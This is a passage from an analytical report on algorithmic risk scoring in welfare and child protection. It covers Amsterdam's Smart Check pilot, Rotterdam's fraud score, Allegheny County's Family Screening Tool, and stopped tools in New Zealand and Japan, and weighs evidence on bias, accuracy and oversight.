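The city's own account is more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is better supported because it includes counts of right and wrong flags for each group. But those counts have a weakness, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. City staff instead ran the journalists' tests and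 sent back totals, and reruns of parts of the city's own analysis did not exactly match the original results.

It is also unclear how directly anyone could compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports, which took part in the same investigation, writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so no comparison was possible. Perhaps staff checked the model's flags but nobody independently screened all the applications. In that case, the only comparison is with caseworkers' earlier results on different applicants.

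### Why the correction did not hold

The model flagged too many applicants because more than half of the cases in its training data were worth investigating, while such cases were much rarer among the ordinary applicants it then assessed.

The original model's results for Dutch applicants show how much precision can depend on the share of applications that need investigation. They imply that the model flagged about 44% of the applications that needed investigation and 26% of those that did not. At those rates, if 500 of 1,000 applications need investigation, the model makes 220 correct flags and 130 wrong ones. If only 70 need it, the same model makes 31 correct flags and 242 wrong ones, and its precision falls from 63% to 11%. The actual drop must have been smaller, since the pilot's precision was close to that of the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low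 and that raising it would have been easy.

No one has established why the bias reversed. One plausible explanation is that the correction was fitted too closely to past applications. The developers had adjusted the weights until the gap between nationalities nearly disappeared in their data. The size of that adjustment depended on who was in the data and on how strongly factors such as previous addresses correlated with nationality. The pilot began about a year after the last of the test applications. If those correlations were weaker among the new applicants, the same adjustment would have overcorrected and shifted errors onto Dutch applicants.

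Some of the reversal may also have been due to chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women. A gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the rate of wrong flags were higher. Still, 1,600 applications is a small sample for detecting such a difference, which may be why the city called its bias test inconclusive.

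A flag counted as wrong when staff decided that the case needed no investigation, a judgment the city admitted was subjective. If staff were more lenient towards one group, the model would therefore appear to have wrongly flagged that group more often.

### Stopping, and what it cost

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to improve it. De Zwart advised the city to stop, arguing that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk.

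Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said that he would have found it very hard to defend an algorithm with so much bias. The city council endorsed his decision in April 2024.

The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The true figure is uncertain because existing staff in several teams did much of the work.

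### Rotterdam's fraud score

Rotterdam used a welfare fraud score from 2017 to 2021 with far weaker checks than Amsterdam's. Its model, which the consulting firm Accenture helped build, ranked people already on welfare. It drew on 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year the city investigated the people with the highest scores, an average of 1,000 people.

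Rotterdam's internal tests found its model only 50% better at predicting fraud than picking people at random. About 21% of randomly chosen recipients had broken a rule, deliberately or not, so perhaps three in ten high scorers had too. The model's code included a test for whether certain groups were overrepresented among the high scorers, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used the test. In their own tests, the journalists found that the model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man. They did not know who had broken the rules, so they could not say how many of these flags were wrong.

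Rotterdam said it later found bias in its own assessments, changed the variables four times and suspended the model when it could not remove the bias. By then, a written question in the Tweede Kamer (2021) had pointed out that the city was increasingly using the model to choose people for checks, yet still called it a pilot after four years. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), a report by an independent advisory committee, made the same complaint. Amsterdam's pilot, by contrast, lasted a few months and ended with a decision.

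Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the bias in Rotterdam's model was visible in its choice of variables before anyone used the model. Reading through a list of variables takes little effort and would probably have caught the worst of Rotterdam's variables. Amsterdam reviewed its list with help from welfare recipients, but its model was still biased.

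### Did the safeguards work?

Smart Check can be seen as a success for the safeguards. The team accepted in advance that uncorrected bias would end the project, the trial was small, and an elected official stopped it even though his staff wanted to continue. The childcare benefits model had no such checks.

Most of the safeguards would have allowed the model into use. The data protection officer, the Personal Data Commission and Deloitte approved it, and after reweighting it passed the main bias test on past data. Only the live pilot exposed the problem, and it involved real applicants, some of whom may have been investigated needlessly. A city that took every other precaution but skipped the pilot could have put the model into daily use, believing it had acted responsibly.

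The project's critics think its aim was wrong. De Zwart says that Amsterdam used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend but still pursued "fundamentally a bad idea". In De Zwart's view, people's past behavior is not a legitimate basis for judging what they will do. Better test results would not have answered this objection or the Participation Council's complaint that the city was processing everyone's data to find a few offenders. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

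Smart Check was also looking for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt, so the council's 3% figure is not quite a fair measure of what the city was trying to do. But it is odd, then, that a flag sent the application to the enforcement department, when a phone call offering help with the form would have served the same purpose. The committee that examined Rotterdam's model allowed profiling under strict conditions, and it judged the ethical risks to be lower when the check that follows is meant to help the person and doesn't treat them as a suspect. It even considered age an acceptable variable, which the Participation Council had called discriminatory. Much of the disagreement about Smart Check is therefore about what happens to people after a flag, which the city could have changed without any model.

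The process was still unfair after Amsterdam stopped the pilot. The city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept and called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said her group had always said the old process discriminated. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

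## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a predictive risk model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people. The tool was the first of its kind in child welfare, and the county hired outside ethicists and evaluators before deploying it. A decade of research suggests that the tool has directed investigations somewhat better and narrowed the gap between Black and White families. But most of these studies evaluate the tool by what the county and the courts later did to a family, and the model was trained on similar decisions. Two of the tool's developers co-wrote the most favorable study.

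### The decision at the hotline

Pennsylvania sorts reports of possible maltreatment into two groups, as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. The county must investigate any report that meets the state's legal definition of abuse. For the others, which mostly allege neglect, a call screener recommends either investigating the report or closing it, and a supervisor approves the choice. The tool is used only for these discretionary reports, which made up 85% of the reports studied. Screeners sent 44% of the discretionary reports for investigation.

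An investigator then visits the home and speaks to people such as teachers and relatives, and must finish within 60 days. In about 9% of the investigated discretionary reports, a child was removed from home within three months. Even the families who keep their children have had a government worker inspect their home and question people who know them.

Before 2016, screeners could already look up a family in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from child welfare, the courts, the jail and other services. The county gave them little guidance on how to weigh those records and could not tell whether they had looked at them. Screeners also rarely learned what happened to a family afterwards, so they had little chance to improve their decisions.

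### What the score predicts

For each child in the household, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses records on the parents, the other children, anyone else in the household and the alleged perpetrator. Race is not one of the inputs.

The developers ranked the estimates for children in past referrals and divided them into 20 equal groups. A score of 20 therefore means that a child's estimated risk would have been among the highest 5% in the past data. It does not mean that removal is likely. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, notes that fewer than half of the children with the top score are later removed.

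The screener sees only the highest score in the household. In the auditors' example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the five-year-old, but the screener sees the 15-year-old's score.

When any child scores above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the tool shows the screener a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor approves closing the report. Since late 2018, the tool has also shown a low-risk notice for families with low scores and no young children. This notice recommends closing the report, but the screener can still investigate without asking a supervisor. For all other families, the screener sees the number and no recommendation. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) notes that nobody outside the intake unit sees the score, so it cannot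 directly influence the investigator.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years. That is misleading, because the model predicts removal from home, which is only a stand-in for harm.

The tool can also influence whether a child is removed. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and a court will seldom remove a child whose family the county has not investigated. The auditors call this a feedback loop. When a removal seems to confirm a high score, it may have happened partly because the score brought the family to the agency's attention.

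### The steps before launch

In 2014 the county's Department of Human Services, with support from the Richard King Mellon Foundation, invited proposals for using its linked records to improve decisions. It chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. Some of the team's members had worked on an earlier project in New Zealand that was shelved. At this stage the department could have rejected every bid, or paid for the research and stopped there.

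The department also sought public feedback, but its account does not indicate that residents could veto the tool. The department's leaders were free to continue despite strong opposition, though it might have persuaded them to stop. The ACLU's auditors later argued that the developers' technical choices had amounted to policy decisions, made without meaningful democratic oversight.

The developers then validated the model on past cases. If it had failed to predict removals, the department would have had good reason to abandon it. But a test on old records cannot show whether the county's computers will feed the model correct data about a live call. A silent test could have shown this, but the department's list of steps does not include one. The omission mattered because the live system turned out to have a fault.

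Two ethicists, Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the planned design, working from two papers the developers had written in early 2016. In *Ethical Analysis* (2017), they found the tool ethically appropriate, largely because it was more accurate than existing practice. Officials agreed in the department's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), giving most weight to the ethicists' point that it would be ethically troubling not to use the most accurate way of predicting risk.

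This argument is weaker than it looks because the tool is accurate at predicting removals, so the case for using it depends on courts and caseworkers having removed the right children in the past. Of the ethicists, Dare worked at the same university as Irene de Haan, a member of the development team, but Gambrill did not. The ethicists could have advised against the tool, and ignoring that advice would have been embarrassing, but the department had commissioned the review and would have decided how to respond. The developers went ahead after the review was finished and the department had replied, according to the department's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017).

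The department advertised for independent evaluators in December 2015, eight months before launch, according to its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Agencies often do this too late. The consulting firm Hornby Zeller Associates studied how the department introduced the tool, and researchers at Stanford University studied its effects. Neither could have blocked the launch, since their reports came out in 2018 and 2019. The foundations that helped fund the work could have withheld their money, but otherwise only the department had the power to refuse the tool at any stage.

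### Whether investigations became better targeted

In the Stanford evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a decision to close a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. They then compared the trend in accurate decisions before the launch with the trend over the 17 months after it.

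According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the result suggests that decisions to investigate became more accurate, particularly for White children, though the study had limited power to detect effects. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool evaluation* (2019), from the developers' research center, reports that racial disparities in case openings also fell. The evaluation covered the score together with the policy changes that came with it, so it cannot show what the score would have achieved without the rule for the highest scores. Further action after an investigation also does not show that the investigation was worthwhile, because the action itself may not have been.

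For some time after the launch, a software fault caused searches of the county's database to wrongly return zeros, so the model missed parts of some families' histories and screeners saw the wrong score. The error was usually small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) tested how screeners responded to these errors by recalculating the scores they should have seen and comparing them with what the screeners had done. The data covered 11,802 discretionary referrals between January 2015 and December 2017.

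Screeners had started to use the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the launch, but they chose different ones. Among referrals whose recalculated scores put them in the high-risk group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The share of investigations that led to neither a new case nor a link to an existing one fell from 63% to 56%.

Screeners did not follow the score blindly. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose real score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all referrals that the tool marked as high-risk, compared with 57% of those it marked as high-risk by mistake. The researchers think screeners could do this because they could still open the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed.

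This is encouraging evidence for keeping a person in charge, with two reservations. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the recalculated score as the right answer, so they show that screeners could often tell when the model had lost some of its data, but not that they could tell when a properly working model was wrong about a family. The researchers also ask whether newer staff, who have always had a score in front of them, would catch such errors. Ten years after the launch, many of the county's screeners are probably in that position.

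### The gap between Black and White families

About 13% of the county's residents are Black, but half of its referrals involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of whether the tool worsened this imbalance, examining 79,725 discretionary referrals from 2010 to 2019. Rittenhouse did not build the tool, but coauthors Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan did. Both still work with the county on other projects and disclose an interest in a data consultancy.

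Before the tool launched, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral if it involved a Black child. Afterwards this gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among referrals with similar scores, allegations and family circumstances, the gap had been 6.4 points and shrank by 3.1. The change was largest for referrals scoring 18 to 20, where a gap of 9.2 points shrank by 6.

The researchers also looked at removals within three months. These had been 3.7 points more common in referrals involving a Black child, and the gap fell by about half. Something else might have changed in the county around 2016, so they used abuse reports as a comparison. The county investigates all abuse reports regardless of score, so a general change in the agency should have affected those too. The comparison gave a similar reduction of 1.7 points, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the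 true effect could be zero.

A narrower gap would be no improvement if the county had achieved it by failing to investigate children in danger or by investigating more White families needlessly. The researchers therefore counted two kinds of apparent mistake, using removal within six months as a sign that a child had needed help. They also counted investigations that confirmed no allegation. The table gives each count as a share of all discretionary referrals.

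| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report closed, child removed within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, no child removed within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All three figures improved for both groups. The researchers stress that the first fell by 22% for White children and only 11% for Black children, which they take as a sign that the tool brought in more high-risk White families. In absolute terms, the two changes are nearly equal, at about three fewer missed cases per 1,000 referrals. However, investigations that did not lead to removal became more common among the highest-scoring referrals. This increase is a consequence of investigating by default, and whether it is justified depends on how much the visits helped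 or harmed those families.

The overall gap in investigations also fell at first and then began to widen again, but the reduction lasted among the highest scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the rule for high scores accounted for much of the effect and warn that a tool without such a rule might have different effects.

The county department's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that the tool reduced the gap in investigations of the highest-risk referrals by 83% and the gap in removals by 73%. The figures published in 2026 are lower, at 65% and roughly half. The two removal figures do not measure quite the same thing, because the county counts only families it had investigated, but the lower numbers are safer to quote.

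Other research seems to conflict with this finding, but the two are compatible. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding them. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that this comparison is purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to decide alone. Screeners who have the score may produce a smaller racial gap than screeners without it, and also a smaller gap than the score would by itself. If so, the county should be wary of any change that makes the score harder to override.

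### The ACLU audit and disability

The ACLU's auditors asked whether the developers could have built a less harmful tool. The county gave the auditors its model weights, along with data on referrals from 2010 to 2014 that was very similar to the records used to train the tool's second version.

They first examined the use of one score for a whole household. By design, about 15% of children score from 18 to 20. Because one high-scoring child is enough to flag a family, the rule would have marked 33% of Black households as high-risk, and 20% of households with no Black member. Even among households of the same size, Black households scored higher on average. The developers had mostly reported the model's accuracy for individual children, which often looked better than its accuracy for households.

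Their second objection was to the data. The model counted whether anyone in the household had ever been on juvenile probation, which applied to 27% of Black households and 9% of others. It also counted whether anyone had ever been in the county jail, which applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of others. Families can never remove these marks, however old the events, and a stay in jail counts even without a conviction. Inputs about mental health and addiction services came from public agencies, so a parent who paid for private treatment would probably not appear. The auditors found that a record of mental health or addiction treatment for the alleged perpetrator raised the score by up to three points when records were otherwise identical.

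The auditors then retrained the model without these inputs. Leaving out juvenile probation lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, and leaving out all the disputed groups of inputs lowered it by less than 0.01. The developers could evidently have built a model without them that ranked children almost as well. However, the AUC describes the whole ranking, and the county's rule applies only at the top. A better test would have compared the number of later removals among the families flagged by each model.

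The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published. The county and the developers have answered similar criticisms elsewhere. The auditors acknowledge that the county required staff to assess every child on a referral before the tool existed. This partly justifies scoring whole households, but it does not explain why a screener should see only the highest score. Rittenhouse and colleagues say that the model uses only information screeners could already see but might not have time to read. This is true, but the model will always count a parent's night in jail 15 years ago, which a screener could dismiss as irrelevant.

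The county's broader defense is that the tool must be compared with what came before, when the county had no structured risk assessment. The research on racial gaps supports this defense. But the audit concerned other versions of the tool that the county could have had with almost no loss of accuracy, and a comparison with 2015 does not address those alternatives.

The health inputs also raised a legal question, because US law prohibits public agencies from discriminating against people with disabilities. In early 2023 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Justice Department was examining the tool for such discrimination. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) lists another AP report, from that March, on how the tool may flag parents with disabilities. It is unclear whether the department reached a finding. The county continues to use the tool.

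### How caseworkers elsewhere use such scores

Douglas County, Colorado, began using a tool from the same Auckland center and randomly assigned screening teams to work with or without it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 recorded meetings in which caseworkers discussed 207 referrals, for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* Only some of these referrals went to teams with access to the tool's risk score, and those teams opened it after a first discussion.

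When the score matched what caseworkers already thought, they said it "sounds about right" and moved on. They found middling scores useless, and one said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." When a score contradicted them, they usually explained it away by saying the tool gave too much weight to old history or did not account for the current report. They were right that the model did not use the new allegation, but some admitted that they had not read the training materials, and some mistakenly assumed that parents' criminal records affected the score.

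A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, but looked again because the score was 16. In the other, they saw a score of 20 and alerted colleagues who were already dealing with the family. Caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Even so, the study shows that an agency can introduce a risk model, train its staff and see almost nothing change. Douglas County had no rule like Allegheny's to make people act on a high score.

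Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, report similarly modest effects in an unnamed large county in the western United States. They had about 130,000 observations, each a child in a particular referral, from October 2020 to September 2023. The county introduced its score in December 2021, and for technical reasons only the teams that met in the morning could see it. They found that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk referrals and moved some families to a less intrusive kind of assessment. Access had no such effect on higher-risk referrals, and the effects faded over time.

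These results are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. According to the paper's summary, the researchers compared the change in morning decisions with the change in afternoon decisions, but according to its discussion of limitations, unreliable timestamps made that design impossible. The main estimates use only 6,845 observations, and morning and afternoon teams received somewhat different kinds of referral. Vaithianathan also led the team that built Allegheny's tool, although the finding of small and fading effects does little to favor her work.

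Randomized trials have found larger benefits. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where chance determined whether supervisors received a score along with the usual records. With the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, and little changed for the others. Repeat reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no sign that racial gaps widened. Supervisors kept their discretion, so a score can evidently change decisions without an automatic rule.

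Rittenhouse and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Grimon and Mills in which giving screening staff a score reduced the number of children hospitalized with injuries. This is perhaps the best evidence in favor of such tools, because hospitalization for an injury does not depend on a caseworker's opinion of the family. The effects look small across a wider area. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, examined 121 counties in eight states and found that using risk models during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment findings by around 1%. The reduction was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children.

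### What spread from Allegheny

Allegheny County has advised other governments that were considering risk models. The ACLU found that child welfare agencies in at least 11 states were using predictive tools by 2021, and that agencies in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered using them. Federal officials now encourage the use of these tools.

The county also planned a second model to find new mothers who might want extra help. It argued that no hotline tool could have helped about 65% of the children who died in the county, because they had never been reported to the department. The technology researcher Michael Veale reviewed the plan in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling* (2019) and urged the county to pledge to use the new score only to offer voluntary services and never to start an investigation. He also wanted families to have another way into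 the program, such as through a health worker's judgment.

Oregon shut down its screening tool in June 2022, according to Saxena and Guha, after concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families. California had already dropped plans for a risk model, partly for the same reason. Later findings from Allegheny suggest that a tool of this kind can narrow racial gaps, but they do not show that Oregon was wrong. Oregon used a different tool in a different agency, so its effects cannot be inferred from Allegheny's results.

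New York City's system, which drew criticism in 2026, applies a score later in the process, when the city's child welfare agency chooses which open investigations to review more closely. A high score there adds scrutiny for a family already under investigation, while in Allegheny it can lead the county to open an investigation.

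## Child-protection prototypes stopped in New Zealand and Japan

New Zealand and Japan both paid for predictive risk models to help protect children, then stopped them before deployment. New Zealand's social development minister halted a planned trial in November 2014 because she thought it would leave babies in danger while officials watched. Japan's government postponed its tool a decade later, after senior child-protection staff disagreed with most of the scores it gave in a test. Neither model influenced a decision about a real child. An older tool in Japan's Mie Prefecture did reach daily use, and some news reports wrongly blamed it for a girl's death.

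### A score for children on welfare

In 2011 the New Zealand government argued in a discussion paper that 15% of the country's children were vulnerable, that help reached them too late and that agencies wasted money on families who did not need it. The Ministry of Social Development then commissioned a University of Auckland team to build a model that could find children at risk before anyone had reported them. Rhema Vaithianathan led the team, and later led the work on Allegheny County's tool. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022) bases its account partly on interviews with the minister and the ministry's former head.

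The team's 2012 model scored a child whenever the family started or resumed receiving a welfare benefit. It predicted whether officials would make a finding of maltreatment before the child turned five. The researchers began with 224 variables from several agencies' records and kept 132. Most of these described the caregiver and the caregiver's partner, including their criminal records and how long the caregiver had recently been on unemployment benefit.

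The researchers tested the model on 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006, one in eight of whom had such a finding by age five. The model's AUC was 0.76, about halfway between chance and perfect ranking, which they called "fair, approaching good".

In October 2012 the government announced that it would develop and test a model of this kind if a feasibility study supported it. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*, the preparations included that study, a privacy impact assessment, an ethical review by the philosopher Tim Dare and a review of the issues for Māori. The ministry concluded that careful use could reduce the ethical problems or that the benefits could outweigh them. Outside experts checked the reviews, but Vaithianathan co-wrote the one on issues for Māori.

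### The study the minister stopped

By November 2014 the ministry wanted to test the model on live data. It proposed to score every child born in New Zealand in 2015, about 60,000 babies, not only those in families on welfare. Researchers would have linked maternity, benefit and child-protection records every week or two. After two years they would have counted how many high-scoring children had come to the authorities' attention. They also planned to compare the model's list with local health boards' lists of babies whose parents might need intensive help, according to McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*.

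The ministry asked a health research ethics committee to consider its application in secret. It also commissioned two academics to give the committee opposing views. Aron Shlonsky of the University of Melbourne found the plan "very compelling" and thought a score could reduce individual bias in risk assessment, provided that effective services followed. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician at the University of Otago, wanted the project stopped. He argued that predicting abuse slightly better would do nothing about poverty and its effects, which he saw as the main causes of abuse. He also expected the model to reinforce the child-protection agency's existing biases, because some families are better able to hide abuse or fight an official finding. The planned study could not have settled that objection, since it would have tested the model against the same agency's records.

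Anne Tolley had just become minister for social development when the ministry sent her a briefing paper on the study, asking her only to note its progress. Beside the description of the study she wrote "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats", and she ordered the work to stop immediately. She also stopped a parallel project to write guidelines for using the score when staff sorted reports of abuse. The ministry withdrew its ethics application, so the committee never had to decide. In July 2015 Tolley had the annotated paper released, and the public learned what had happened.

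Tolley believed that officials would withhold help from high-scoring children for two years to see whether they came to harm. The ministry says it never planned this, and that police and social workers would have responded to reports as usual and every child would have had the usual services. Others shared her reading. The children's commissioner, Russell Wills, said no ethics committee in the country would accept a study that did not intervene when risks were high. Jacinda Ardern, the opposition's spokesperson for children, said in *Bennett's legacy a test for Tolley* (2015) that the government had approved such a trial in 2012. That overstates the government's decision, because the 2012 announcement depended on further study and the 2014 proposal still needed approval from both the minister and the ethics committee.

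In 2021 interviews with Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, Tolley gave broader reasons for refusing the model. She felt that academics and bureaucrats had designed it without knowing what happened in practice, and said she could have named the ten families in her district who most needed attention. She also could not see what an official was supposed to say on the doorstep of a family with a high score. She might therefore have refused the model even if she had understood the study correctly, though she was recalling her reasons seven years later.

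### Testing a prediction without acting on it

The ministry still faced a dilemma. Suppose a model flags 1,000 newborns, and 400 of them will be maltreated unless someone helps. If officials do not act on the scores, they will later count 400 cases and correctly put the model's precision at 40%. If they offer every flagged family intensive support and it prevents half the cases, they will count 200, and the model's precision will appear to be only 20% because the support worked. Closer contact could also raise the count, since visitors may notice maltreatment that would otherwise go unrecorded. Acting on the scores therefore distorts the measurement of the model's precision, but not acting means holding a list of 1,000 babies while knowing that many of them will come to harm.

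Dare replied, correctly, that during the study the children would have received the same services as they would have without it. Silent tests in medicine rest on the same reasoning. But in the usual silent test a doctor still reads every patient's scan, whereas nobody would have looked into the circumstances of most of the flagged babies unless someone reported a concern. The ministry also knew from past records that the scores had some predictive value, so it could not easily claim that it had no information worth acting on. However, Pierse pointed out that even children in the highest-risk 1% would probably not suffer abuse. Sending social workers to all of them would have intruded on many families by mistake.

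Testing on past records avoids the dilemma, because researchers already know what happened and cannot leave anyone unprotected. Vaithianathan's team had done this in 2012. But it cannot show whether agencies can link a newborn's records correctly and quickly enough, which was part of what the ministry wanted to learn. Allegheny County skipped that check and ended up showing its staff wrong scores.

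The ministry could also have saved each baby's records at birth and calculated the scores two years later. It would have learned how accurate the model was on new children without ever holding a list of flagged babies, though some critics would have accused it of choosing not to know which babies were at risk. An agency can also give the score to randomly chosen staff and compare what happens to the children, as Northampton County later did. This tests whether the score helps, which matters more than whether its predictions are accurate, but the agency must be willing to act on scores before it knows how good they are.

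The ministry chose a much smaller test, costing up to $100,000. It planned to give about 20 anonymized past cases to two groups of social workers, show the scores to only one group, and compare both groups' decisions with an expert panel's. The sample was very small, and the test could show whether seeing the scores moved social workers closer to the experts, but not whether the predicted harm occurred.

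Vaithianathan had lost hope before the minister's note became public. Her university, AUT, reported in *Economics professor disappointed by limited plans for child abuse prediction tool* (May 2015) that the ministry was unlikely ever to use the tool as she had envisioned. RNZ's *MSD urged to adopt predictive tool to identify at risk children* reports that she called the ministry's decision unethical and argued that early help stops risks from building up in a child's life. Brendan Boyle, who ran the ministry at the time, told Bukowitz and O'Loughlin that an agency cannot simply add such a model to existing practice, and that it should build up a minister's understanding gradually before asking for support.

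### When a pilot counts as research

New Zealand's ministry went to an ethics committee because it had designed a research study. An agency that starts using a score without designing a study may never have to. In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule sets out when research that participating federal departments conduct or fund needs ethics review. A project counts as research on human subjects if it is a systematic investigation meant to produce generalizable knowledge and the investigators either interact with living people or use private information that identifies them. An institutional review board, usually a university or hospital ethics committee, then normally has to approve the project, and the people studied normally have to consent unless the board waives that requirement.

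Whether a pilot counts as research under the American definition depends largely on its purpose. A county that tests a risk score only to improve its own hotline can reasonably say it is not doing research. A university that studies the same pilot with federal money in order to publish general findings probably is, even though the families and scores are identical. New Zealand's two-year study would clearly have met the definition, because it had a research protocol and used identifiable records. A test on anonymized past cases generally would not.

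Even a pilot that counts as research may not need an ethics review, because the Common Rule exempts research and demonstration projects that a federal agency conducts, supports or approves to study or improve public benefit and service programs. The exemption dates from 1983, seven years after a federal court ruled in *Crane v. Mathews* that Georgia needed an ethics review before it could try charging small fees to patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Under the current rule, the federal agency must list an exempt project on a public website before it begins, but the rule requires neither a review board's approval nor consent, even when the subjects are children. The child-welfare pilots that the Administration for Children and Families began funding in 2026 could qualify, although a university partner might still insist on its own review.

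There is a good argument for the exemption, since governments change their programs constantly and could hardly evaluate a new rule if each recipient could opt out. But a review board would ask what happens to a child whom the model flags, and an exempt project may start without anyone outside the agency asking this. The rules can also discourage careful testing, because a silent test that changes nothing for families may need a full ethics review, while putting the same model straight into daily use requires none.

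### The tool in Mie Prefecture

In Japan, local child consultation centers handle reports of abuse. They can take children under 18 into temporary custody, in principle for up to two months. In fiscal 2022, which ended in March 2023, the centers dealt with a record 214,843 abuse cases and took children into custody for abuse 29,860 times. They are chronically short of staff. In March 2019 the national government decided to speed up the development of AI that could help the centers judge how urgent a case was.

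Mie Prefecture had started years earlier, after two babies died from abuse in fiscal 2012. *三重県におけるAIを活用した児童虐待支援システムの導入について*, by Mie's child consultation center (三重県児童相談センター), explains that before designing any tool, the center decided staff should accept that they will sometimes take a child into custody needlessly, because the alternative is that a child dies while they wait to be certain. The center began using a risk checklist in fiscal 2014 and built up about 6,000 records. A team at a national research institute used these records to develop an AI system, which Mie tried in two centers from July 2019 and introduced in all of them a year later. The research leader founded a company, AiCAN, to supply the system.

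When Mie announced the launch, it said that the first response to a report had taken about 10 hours in the best cases, down from 26. It also said that staff could share photographs and write up notes away from the office, but none of these benefits concerned whether staff took the right children into custody.

The girl who died was born in 2019. Her mother said she could not raise her, and the center took the baby into custody, then returned her on conditions that included a place at a nursery. In February 2022 the nursery reported suspected abuse. Staff could not tell whether her light bruises came from abuse, and her mother seemed willing to accept guidance, so they left the girl at home and planned regular checks. They did not manage to meet the family again. The girl died in May 2023, aged four, and police arrested her mother.

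It then emerged that the AI system had given her case a figure of 39%. *児童虐待評価AIをめぐる報道を振り返っておく* (Kishimoto and Kudo [岸本 and 工藤], 2025), which reconstructs both Japanese cases, shows that the center decided not to take her into protective custody the day before anyone ran the analysis. The prefecture's review committee found no sign in the login records that the caseworker or any supervisor had looked at the AI's result on the day they decided. Fox News had wrongly reported that the police made the decision and that AI influenced it.

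The figure was also easy to misread. It meant that staff had taken children into custody in 39% of similar past cases, not that the girl had a 39% chance of being harmed. Those decisions depended on more than danger. The custody shelters at two of Mie's centers had room for only 35 children in total, and Japanese centers often cannot take in a child they want to protect because they have no free place. A low percentage could therefore partly reflect full shelters.

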